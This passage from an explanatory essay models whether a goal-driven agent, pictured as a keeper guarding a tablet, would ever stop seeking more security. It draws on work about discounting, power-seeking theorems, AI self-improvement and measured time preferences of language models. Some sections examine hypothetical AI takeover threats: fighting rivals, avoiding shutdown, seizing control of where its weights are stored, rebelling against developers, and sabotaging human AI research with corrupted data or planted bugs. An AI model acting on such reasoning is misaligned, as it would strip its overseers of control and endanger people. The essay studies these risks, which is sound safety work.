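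The survival result also leaves out natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count any natural risk the planner can't avoid as part of the discount rate, and they define "survival" as humanity never destroying itself. If the natural risk were 1 in 870,000 per year, the tightest of the bounds Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated, the simulated civilisation would have about a 21% chance of lasting a million years.

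Finally, the model has one planner who makes the best choice for everyone. Shulman objected to this when Aschenbrenner posted a draft of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. He argued that much of the danger comes from rivalry, which can lead countries to take risks at any level of wealth. Each may refuse to slow down because the others would gain an advantage, even if all of them would give up a great deal to be safe.

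A model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence supports his concern. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that if the market is large enough, companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the size of the market.

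## What if some hazard cannot be removed, or protection brings its own dangers?

The planner in the growth models could always lower the hazard by giving up enough consumption. The tablet's keeper may have no such option against comets, with their one-in-a-million yearly chance of destroying the tablet. The hazard has two parts. One is a removable part r, which includes floods and thieves. The other is a *hazard floor* f, the part that no spending can remove. The tablet's expected life is

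1/(f + r)

which can never exceed 1/f, here a million years. The marginal value of safety is 1/(f + r)², which can never exceed 1/f².

| Removable hazard per year | Expected life with the comets | Gain from halving the removable hazard | Same gain if there were no comets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 997 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91,000 years | 76,000 years | 100,000 years |
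| 1 in a million | 500,000 years | 167,000 years | a million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 990,000 years | 4,900 years | 100 million years |
| 1 in a trillion | a million years | half a year | a trillion years |

A floor limits the value of safety just as a discount rate does, because both add a constant to the hazard in the formula. With comets as the floor and no discount rate, a keeper who values each year as much as one book, and gives up one book each time it halves the removable hazard, would stop when that hazard reached about 2 in a trillion. With a 1% discount rate and no comets, it stopped at 1 in 5,000.

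But unlike a discount rate, which is part of the agent's values, a floor is a claim about the world that may be wrong. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 10% chance that engineers could learn to deflect every comet, and that no other danger is unavoidable. When the removable hazard is one in a billion, halving it again adds 500 years if the comets are unstoppable and a billion years if they aren't. The expected gain is about 100 million years, nearly all of it from the 10% case. So a floor caps the value of safety only for an agent that is certain of it. The keeper isn't certain, and so has a strong reason to study comets.

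### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

A project's risk can also have a floor because of dangers that other people could remove but the project can't. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, or 10^16 years of human life. One of their three models puts the biological risk at 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century. These numbers give a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, while many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars.

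Thorstad objects that people saved from a pandemic could still die out for some other reason. Let r be the total risk of extinction per century, and b the part of it that comes from biological threats. If the programme cuts b by 1% in every century, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b))

expected years of life, where 10^12 is the number of life-years in one century. If it cuts b only in the present century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r. Thorstad thinks this second case is more realistic, for the same reason as in his objection to Bostrom.

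The table gives the price per life-year for the same model of biological risk. The first two rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies the same formulas to a lower total risk.

| Total risk per century | Price if the cut lasts for every century | Price if the cut lasts for this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.18 to $0.50 | $180 to $500 |

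For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. If the total risk is 20%, eliminating the biological risk would lengthen humanity's expected future of about 400 years by only six weeks to four months.

At a total risk of 1%, the lasting cut costs the same as in the original estimate, but only by coincidence. The formula multiplies the benefit by roughly 1/r², which at 1% is 10,000, the same as the number of centuries in a million years. At lower total risks, a lasting cut is more cost-effective than Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought, because their calculation in effect counts only one century's reduction.

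The correction is sound for a project that can affect only one danger, but it matters much less to a guardian that can work on all of them. If somebody else lowered the total risk from 20% to 1%, the lasting biosecurity programme would become 400 times as valuable. Each danger the guardian removes therefore makes removing the others more worthwhile, until only the risk that cannot be removed is left.

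### Why bodies don't repair themselves forever

Animals face dangers that no amount of bodily repair can prevent. Biologists call this extrinsic mortality, which *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* defines as a risk of death that doesn't depend on the organism's strategy for surviving and reproducing. The biologist Thomas Kirkwood built his *disposable soma* theory of ageing around the fact that an organism can't use the same resources both to maintain its soma (the body, apart from its reproductive cells) and to reproduce. A mouse that will probably be eaten within a year or two gains little from a body that could last for thirty. *Senescence*, a review of theories of ageing, explains that natural selection should therefore favour upkeep only for as long as the animal would need it in the wild.

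The keeper who divided its income between walls and readers had a similar choice. Let s be the share of resources that an animal uses for upkeep. Suppose its hazard from bodily failure is a/s, its hazard from predators is f, and it produces offspring in proportion to the remaining share, 1 − s. Its expected number of offspring is then proportional to

(1 − s)/(f + a/s)

Without predators, the best share for upkeep is one half. It falls to 41% if f equals a, to 23% if f is ten times a, and to 9% if f is a hundred times a.

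This sum assumes a population of steady size, but real populations can grow. In a growing population, early offspring count for more because they start to multiply sooner. Extra deaths at every age slow that growth, which makes late offspring count for relatively more and offsets the smaller chance of living to have them. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* therefore shows that, contrary to a common belief, adding the same mortality at every age doesn't by itself change how strongly selection acts at each age. The effect of the added mortality depends on what happens when a population becomes crowded. In simulations that build on Kirkwood's theory, *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging* finds that higher outside mortality can lead to faster or slower ageing. Slower ageing tends to evolve when mating takes a lot of energy, because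 animals then need time to build up reserves.

So the biology supports the claim that unavoidable danger can make endless upkeep wasteful, but not the simpler rule that more danger always means less upkeep. The claim also depends on the animal having offspring to invest in instead. An agent with no aim besides guarding its outcome would still spend everything on protection.

### What physics allows

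A comet is a local danger, and an advanced guardian might learn to deflect it. Some limits would apply to every guardian, however advanced.

Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form at random and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculate a rate of about 10^(−871) bubbles per billion years in a cube some 3.3 billion light years across. For the tablet, that is a hazard of very roughly 10^(−877) per year. The exponent is uncertain by hundreds, because it depends on precise values for the strength of the strong nuclear force and the mass of the top quark, a heavy elementary particle. The danger also might not exist. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*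 (2026), space is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below about 171.5 GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses. The average of the measurements is within about one standard error of that limit. Both results assume that no undiscovered particles affect the calculation.

Matter may decay too, although nobody has ever seen a proton do so. *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) reports that the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime to 2.4 × 10^34 years for the best-studied kind of decay. Experiments in the 1980s ruled out an early theory that predicted about 10^30 years. Some other theories predict about 10^35 years, which a larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, will be able to test after it starts work in 2028. Super-Kamiokande's *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate event for each of two other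 kinds of decay, and background noise can explain both.

If protons and neutrons last 10^35 years on average, a one-kilogram tablet would lose one of them about every 170 million years. The keeper could replace the losses from a store of stone, but the store would decay too. A store a trillion times as heavy as the tablet would last only about 28 average lifetimes. Proton decay therefore acts more like a final date, which a larger store can postpone a little, than like a hazard floor, which makes loss equally likely at any time.

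Guards and repairs also need energy. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal for how living things could think forever on a finite supply of energy. In his model, an organism's rate of thinking is proportional to its temperature, and its rate of energy use is proportional to the temperature squared. As with a falling hazard, whether each total is finite depends on how fast the rate falls. If the temperature falls as t^(−α), with α above ½ and no greater than 1, total thinking is infinite but total energy use is finite.

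The plan fails if the temperature can't keep falling. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours seems to, space never gets colder than about 2.67 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). Each irreversible step of computation then uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of steps. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that life can't be eternal if consciousness is a form of computation, except perhaps as an endless reshuffling of the same data. *Universal Limits on Computation* likewise derives a finite lifetime for any civilisation in such a universe.

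*Scientific Eschatology* suggests that engineers could collect the faint heat of the cosmic horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and use it to run an engine forever. The proposal looks weak because the engine needs a boiler hotter than the horizon, and ordinary lenses and mirrors can't heat anything above the temperature of the source. But the argument for a finite supply depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, and that is now in doubt. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, review evidence that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, is changing over time. The evidence has a statistical strength of 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, down from 4.2, while physicists usually require five for a discovery. In the model of changing dark energy that they plot, matter dominates the universe again in about six billion years, and the expansion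 slows forever. Distant galaxies would then no longer be permanently out of reach.

The universe might also end at a fixed time. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and everything will collapse in a "Big Crunch". In the model in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025), this happens when the universe is 33 billion years old, about 19 billion years from now. A related calculation in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) gives a total lifetime of 35 billion years. *On the Origin and Fate of Our Universe* (2025) derives a maximum of about two trillion years from an unproven conjecture in string theory.

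Even the earliest of these dates does little to reduce how much the keeper gives up for protection. If the universe ended in 19 billion years, halving a hazard of one in a trillion per year would still add about 90 million expected years. A keeper who gave up one book per halving would stop at a hazard of around 1 in 10^20 per year.

### A tiny chance of lasting forever

For an agent that values an outcome only if it lasts forever, any floor on the hazard makes every plan worthless. If the agent is certain that there is a floor, it has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

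But physics doesn't justify certainty that the floor is real. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it isn't. A plan's value is then one billionth of the chance that the plan would preserve the tablet forever in a universe without the floor. The one-billionth factor is the same for every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best, and the keeper acts as if the floor didn't exist. It would even give up a vault certain to last a billion years for a machine that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of protecting the tablet forever and otherwise destroys it immediately.

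A second aim can prevent this. Suppose the keeper also prints books, and values the tablet lasting forever as much as a million books. The best possible plan for protecting the tablet is then worth only a thousandth of a book, so the keeper goes back to printing.

A keeper who counts every year equally can make the same gamble for a different reason. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work. Each exchange looks very attractive, but after 50,000 exchanges the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

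Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- *Timid* theories sometimes refuse to accept a tiny extra risk, however large the possible gain.
- *Reckless* theories would give up any certain finite benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- *Non-transitive* theories allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

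An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. The keeper who counts every year equally is therefore reckless. A keeper with a 1% yearly discount rate is timid, because even a perfectly safe tablet is worth only 100 discounted years to it. It would exchange a tablet with a 0.1% yearly hazard for a gamble on permanent safety only if the gamble were at least 91% likely to succeed.

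Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession". Whatever finite lifespan a reckless agent could have for certain, it would prefer a tiny chance of some enormously longer but still finite one. Living forever is better still, so the agent must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. Given one more fairly mild assumption, it will always choose the plan with the higher chance of an infinite payoff, however much it loses if the plan fails.

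They don't think timidity is an easy solution. A timid theory must turn down at least one of the devil's exchanges, and its recommendations can depend on events in distant places that nobody can affect. Reckless theories can rank a gamble above every one of its possible results.

An obsession with infinity might not ordinarily change the keeper's choices much. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps our descendants flourish for a very long time probably also gives them the best chance of finding an infinite payoff. The keeper's walls and spare copies are similarly useful whether the goal is to last a million years or forever. The obsession changes the keeper's choices when pursuing a slim chance of an endless future means risking a long finite one.

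### When protection adds danger

A guard can steal, and scaffolding can fall on the tablet. Suppose that spending s units on protection leaves an outside hazard of a/s, as on the expensive cost curve, but also creates a new hazard of b × s. The total is

h = a/s + b·s

This is lowest when the next unit of spending creates as much hazard as it removes, which happens at

s = √(a/b)

The lowest possible hazard is 2√(ab). The table uses a = 10^(−4) and b = 10^(−6).

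| Spending | Outside hazard | Hazard from the protection | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 9,900 years |
| 10 units | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 years |
| 100 units | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 years |
| 1,000 units | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |

A keeper is safest spending 10 units. Spending 100 is no safer than spending 1, and spending 1,000 is less safe than either.

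Unlike a floor or a discount rate, this limit stops even an agent that has no other use for its resources. An eleventh unit does harm, so a keeper that cares only about the tablet would leave it unspent, as long as unused resources are harmless.

The keeper can lower this limit, however, if it finds a way to reduce b. Halving b raises the best level of spending by 41% and cuts the lowest possible hazard by 29%. The keeper therefore has a reason to make its protection safer as well as stronger. Whether the hazard can keep falling towards zero depends on whether b can keep falling too.

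Complexity is one source of b. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest a tree of repair systems for preserving copies, but any added system might contain a flaw. They accept that expanding the scheme beyond a certain point would bring no further benefit.

Protection can also provoke conflict. If the keeper buys all the high ground and hires an army, its neighbours may attack before the army grows larger, even if they have no interest in the tablet. An AI that took over power stations to protect one object would give people a reason to shut it down.

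### Would a guardian make itself more capable?

A guardian could also try to become more intelligent, but this might change its goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He says an improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that an AI smarter than humans might threaten us.

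Salib begins with an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI and copies this goal exactly, the new AI will try to maximise the number *it* makes, so the two will compete for steel. Millions of exact copies of the original could become rivals for the same reason. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for its own actions.

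Linking both AIs to a single shared reward wouldn't solve the problem either. An AI may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. An AI rewarded for paperclips might likewise come to value bending metal, while its successor came to value casting metal. Each would then have a reason to stop the other from using the steel, and the successor might destroy the original first.

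Salib then asks whether an AI would recognise this danger in time. That depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, understanding the risk, and giving a successor the right goal. Salib thinks understanding the risk is the easiest, since most people can do it, and controlling a successor's goal is the hardest, since nobody has managed it. In that order, AIs would stop improving themselves at roughly human ability until they could control a successor's goal. Some other orders look more dangerous, but most are likely only if controlling an AI's goal is easier than it seems, in which case humans could probably do it too.

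This argument applies only partly to the tablet's keeper. Two keepers who want the same tablet to stay intact aren't rivals, because their goal doesn't depend on who guards it. Salib makes the same exception for AIs that value every paperclip in the universe equally. An upgraded successor might still fail to learn the goal, but whether that risk makes upgrading a bad choice depends on what the keeper values.

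Suppose an upgrade permanently halves the tablet's 0.1% yearly hazard, but has a 10% chance of producing a successor that destroys the tablet. A keeper with a hundred-year task should refuse, because even perfect safety would add only 9.5 percentage points to its chance of success. A keeper who counts every year equally should accept, since the upgrade raises the expected life from 1,000 to 1,800 years. As with the devil's exchanges, the same reasoning would have it accept fifty such upgrades in a row, which would raise the expected life to nearly six million billion years but leave only a 0.5% chance that the tablet survived them all.

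A patient keeper may do better by waiting, as Salib predicts. If a century of research would reduce the chance of a bad successor from 10% to 1%, waiting gives an expected life of about 1,890 years, even though a flood might come first. Waiting becomes more attractive as the outside hazard falls, so a keeper that is already fairly safe has good reason to improve itself slowly.

An AI that is cautious about self-improvement might still interfere with people. Salib suggests that AIs might try to stop humans from building better systems, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would fear a more capable AI whoever built it, and would expect their owners to stop running them once something better was available.

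### Removing the source of conflict

A strong enough agent might respond to the danger of conflict by defeating everyone who could threaten it. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a superintelligence could see humans as a threat even if the humans didn't want its resources, because they might build a rival that did.

Suppose the hazard from protection in the earlier table comes entirely from nervous neighbours. The keeper can live alongside them, spend 10 units on protection and accept a hazard of 1 in 50,000 per year, or it can fight them. If it loses, the tablet is destroyed at once. If it wins, it can spend 1,000 units without provoking anyone, which lowers the hazard to 1 in 10 million per year.

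A keeper with a hundred-year task or a 1% discount rate should fight only if its chance of losing is below about 0.2%. But a keeper who counts every year equally should fight even with a 99% chance of losing, because winning would extend the expected life from 50,000 years to 10 million.

The last result assumes that victory removes the danger for good. Victory wouldn't do that if new rivals kept appearing, or if the hazard came from faulty repair systems or successors with different goals. The keeper might also do better to delay a fight if it is growing stronger than its neighbours, though its growing strength would give them a reason to strike first.

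Much therefore depends on whether the two sides can make an agreement that each can check. If the keeper could prove that its army would never leave the hill, its neighbours would have less to fear, and b would fall without a war. Salib expects AIs to be better than humans at such agreements, partly because they might be able to show each other their code. An AI might have trouble making one with people, who have no code to show in return.

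## Do AI systems have goals to which the argument applies?

The tablet's keeper has its goal by assumption. A real AI system gets its goals, if it has any, from training, and they may not be the ones its developers intended. For the argument to apply to such a system, four things would have to be true of it:

- It wants some state of the world to persist after its current task ends.
- It discounts later times little or not at all. (As the growth models showed, an agent that discounts could still spend heavily on safety if it became rich enough to have little else to gain.)
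- It acts on small changes in probability, such as a cut in yearly risk from one in a million to one in two million.
- It has no other aims, including scruples about how it gets its way, that outweigh the gain.

Researchers have measured time preference by offering language models imaginary money.

### How patient are language models?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of two years, money two years away has a weight of one half. The weights for GPT-4o, now an old model, lay close to a hyperbolic curve and far from an exponential one. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones, although the main analysis left out models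 whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. Their data don't establish this, because a hyperbolic discount curve can be steep or shallow and the longest delay was five years. Whether the value of safety has a ceiling depends on how much weight models give to outcomes centuries away, which they did not test.

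Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one weeks or months later. The answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of the hyperbolic curve.

| Who answered | k per day | Delay at which money loses half its value |
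|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

The models appear to discount the future less steeply than people do, but more steeply than the keepers in the earlier examples. A k of 0.0016 per day is 58% per year, so a year one century away would count only 1.7% as much as the present one. If the hyperbolic curve continued forever, each further halving of a small hazard would still be worth about 1.2 discounted years, but a questionnaire about the next few months can't show that the curve continues forever.

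Closer testing showed much less patience than the questionnaire had. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the later sum at which a model changed its answer, going up to 20 times the sum offered today. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, this gave an average k of 0.076, thirty times the questionnaire's figure, with values as high as 0.657 on single questions. When the model reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

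Stronger models did much better on a test with deadlines. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a far larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. One small Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that they can reason about a deadline, but it doesn't show whether they care about anything that happens after it.

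*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar disorder. Most of the models in its tests, including several that reason before answering, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shrank.

Developers may also be able to adjust a model's time preference directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to the internal activity of a small Qwen model, which raised the odds of it favouring long-term answers over short-term ones to about 3.4 times their original level. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

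### From stated choices to conduct

A model may answer questions about money without wanting money. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model compared 20 cents in four weeks with slightly smaller sums sooner. It then said that it had no personal preferences and no use for money, and that it had used research on hyperbolic discounting to estimate where a typical person would switch. Models' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, but a system trained on a great deal of writing about human impatience could reproduce the human discounting pattern whether or not it cared about time.

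The role a prompt assigns can change the answer too. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues used a game in which one player divides a pot of money and the other must accept the split. Some models advised the divider to give the other player almost nothing, but gave nearly half when they played the divider themselves. The models' preferences seemed fairly consistent within this game, but they were less stable in a more complex economic problem.

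Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether stated preferences predict behaviour. They gave models 24 profiles, with priorities such as concern for the environment, and measured the resulting preferences with 15 standard instruments. The models then played three games in which their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment could conflict. The measured preferences didn't consistently predict how the models played. Preferences inferred from play in one game did help predict play in the others, so the models may have had fairly stable tendencies that the instruments missed.

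Their method also separates impatience from poor planning, which can produce the same behaviour. One parameter measures how much less a model cares about later results, and another measures how often it looks only one step ahead. A model that rarely plans ahead will neglect the future even if it values every year equally. Better planning could make it act on distant consequences without changing its values. Short-sighted behaviour in present models is therefore weak evidence about how more capable models would behave.

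Stated preferences may not produce effort either. In an experiment described on an online forum, researchers worked out which outcomes seven models preferred, then told the models that a winning essay, translation or other piece of writing would bring about a particular outcome. The writing was no better when the model preferred the outcome, though it improved when the prompt simply demanded more effort. Perhaps the models didn't believe that anything was at stake. But if a model's stated preference for an outcome doesn't lead it to write a better essay, that preference is a poor reason to expect the model to work at protecting the outcome.

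### Why the training discount doesn't settle it

The discount factor that developers used in training affects which habits training strengthens, but the trained system need not adopt it as a preference. Looking it up therefore would not establish how much the system discounts the future.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recalls an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. The agent had picked up a habit that did no harm during training, but someone who saw only the cleared land might instead infer that it steeply discounted the future.

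A system that developers reward only for short tasks might still acquire a lasting aim, either because the aim helped with many of those tasks or because the system learned from text by people who care about their descendants. Redwood Research adds that short-term preferences might turn into longer-term ones while an AI is in use. So making a system myopic, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne suggested as a safeguard, would take more than choosing a low discount factor.

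### What would nearly any goal require?

If an AI's goals are hard to measure, one might try to predict its behaviour from what almost any goal would require. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this idea precise. Tarsney imagines an agent that passes through a finite series of choices and chance events and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer knows nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

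An agent has more power, in his sense, when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it over the other. If the extra options widen the agent's range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost surely choose that position and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent gets only what it could have had by doing nothing.

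Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With ten outcomes, for example, a "veto" might let the agent rule out any one and leave the other nine equally likely. A "boost" might let it raise one outcome's probability to 25% and leave the others at 8.3% each.

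| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney calls agents that like most outcomes "easy to please". The tablet's keeper is one, because any world with an intact tablet satisfies it. It would choose the veto, and a flood wall is a kind of veto. An agent that is easy to please can therefore still be harmful, since it may want a great deal of power to prevent the few outcomes it dislikes.

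The theory is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find that chance tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without such power or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for so much control, Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be of relatively little help in predicting what AIs will do.

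His framework also can't represent a keeper who gives every year equal weight, forever, because the framework allows only finitely many choices and utilities between 0 and 1. It gives a reason an agent might seek power, but not a reason the agent would never have enough security.

### What an agent with several aims would do

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad shares Gallow's view that power could be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. He adds that even agents that pursue power might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

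How well such scruples hold depends on how much an agent has to gain. Suppose the keeper could steal some steel that would permanently halve the tablet's hazard, and it minds stealing as much as losing 10,000 years of the tablet's existence. With a 1% discount rate it will never steal, because even perfect safety is worth only 100 discounted years. If it counts every year equally, it stays honest at a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000, where the theft would gain 1,000 years. At one in a million, the theft would gain a million years, so the keeper steals. The safer the tablet becomes, the less its scruples restrain it, unless they are absolute rules that no gain can outweigh. (Tarsney leaves aversions to particular kinds of action out of his proofs, and accepts that they could stop an agent from seeking power.)

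Thorstad also criticises proofs that rely on counting goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that under most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does best to keep its options open. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so under most of these assignments it does best to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replaces that single state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that under most assignments the agent does best to go there. One could reply that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, but this concedes that the number of available states is not a good guide to what the agent would want.

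This objection is strong against counting arguments, but it doesn't apply to Tarsney's result about a position that expands an agent's options in every direction. Any agent with preferences would choose such a position, however it acquired them. The argument about lasting outcomes doesn't depend on counting goals either. It assumes one kind of goal, so its relevance to AI systems depends on how likely training is to produce that kind.

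Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to badly wrong goals than the simple game-playing agents in most examples, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence against the fear that such systems would misread their instructions. But GPT-4o again only said what it would do, and a system can understand a moral rule without caring about it.

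### Lazy and easily satisfied AIs

An AI with a lasting goal might still do nothing drastic if it disliked effort, or if it were a *satisficer*, an agent that stops looking once a result is good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither trait would last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another of their book's online resources, they add that even if a lazy AI didn't build a harder-working successor, it might remove its own laziness if that took little effort.

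They also doubt that training could fix the problem. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an international project that penalises an AI whenever it does more than a problem requires. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch" that would fail in a superintelligence. Their main reason is that it is simpler and more stable to plan by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They call their point that one unsatisfied preference leaves the whole set unsatisfied a simplification of this deeper reason.

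The successor argument shows that a lazy AI could build something dangerous, but not that it would. A satisficer with a good enough wall has no reason to build a better builder. It also has no reason not to, unless it shares the worry Salib describes, that a successor could have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the instability based on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, and cite no experiment that tests it.

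Satisficing can let a guardian stop reducing risk, but not if its standard covers all future time. A keeper that wants the tablet always to have a 99% chance of surviving the next hundred years can hold the hazard at 1 in 10,000 per year and stop improving its defences. The tablet will eventually be lost, but the keeper will have met its standard until then. A keeper that wants a 99% chance of the tablet lasting *forever* is also a satisficer, but it must keep the cumulative hazard over all future time below about 0.01.

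Redwood Research proposes giving AIs things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score for each task, as long as developers don't catch them behaving dangerously. Developers would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the best such thing they could offer. If an AI wanted nothing else, it would gain by rebelling only if its chance of success were more than 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep their word. If it thought they were 90% likely to do so, it would cooperate unless its chance of success was above 89%.

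This bargain mostly doesn't cover lasting outcomes. Redwood Research considers preferences about the far future hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens then. Suppose an AI wants a company to store its weights, the numbers that make up the model, permanently. Storage needs few resources, but no company can guarantee to protect the files for a million years. An AI that cares about the next decade might accept the company's promise, but one that values every year equally could gain a great deal by taking control of the storage itself.

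The bargain can also fail if an AI mainly wants high scores but has a weaker desire for long-term power. Once its desire for scores is satisfied, the AI may act mainly on its desire for power. It may also doubt the developers' promise or conceal what it wants. When the post's author tried a version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, with donations to charity as payment, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

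Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work on AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, because such AIs might be confident of winning. It hopes mainly to get honest help from earlier systems that can't yet take over. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction concerns superintelligence, so their disagreement with Redwood is narrower than it first appears.

### Extrapolating from present models

Predictions about far more capable AIs often rely on trends from smaller models to larger ones, but the trends that Mazeika and colleagues found support different predictions. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as the keeper does. But a typical gamble in the study was a 50% chance of $100. A model could value that gamble correctly and still ignore the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-two-million chance, as most people do.

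Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. Of the preferences measured, this is the closest to wanting a lasting outcome, since an agent that wants its values to stay the same may want that for as long as it exists. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, a competing aim that could hold a guardian back. The doubts about stated preferences apply to both trends, since both come from choices between described outcomes.

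A better test would give a model something to protect and a way to protect it, then check whether it ever stopped adding defences. One of the games Abels and colleagues used, a collective-risk dilemma, comes fairly close. Players pay into a common fund to avoid a probable loss for everyone. But the game ends after a set number of rounds, so even a perfectly patient player has no reason to pay for safety beyond the last round.
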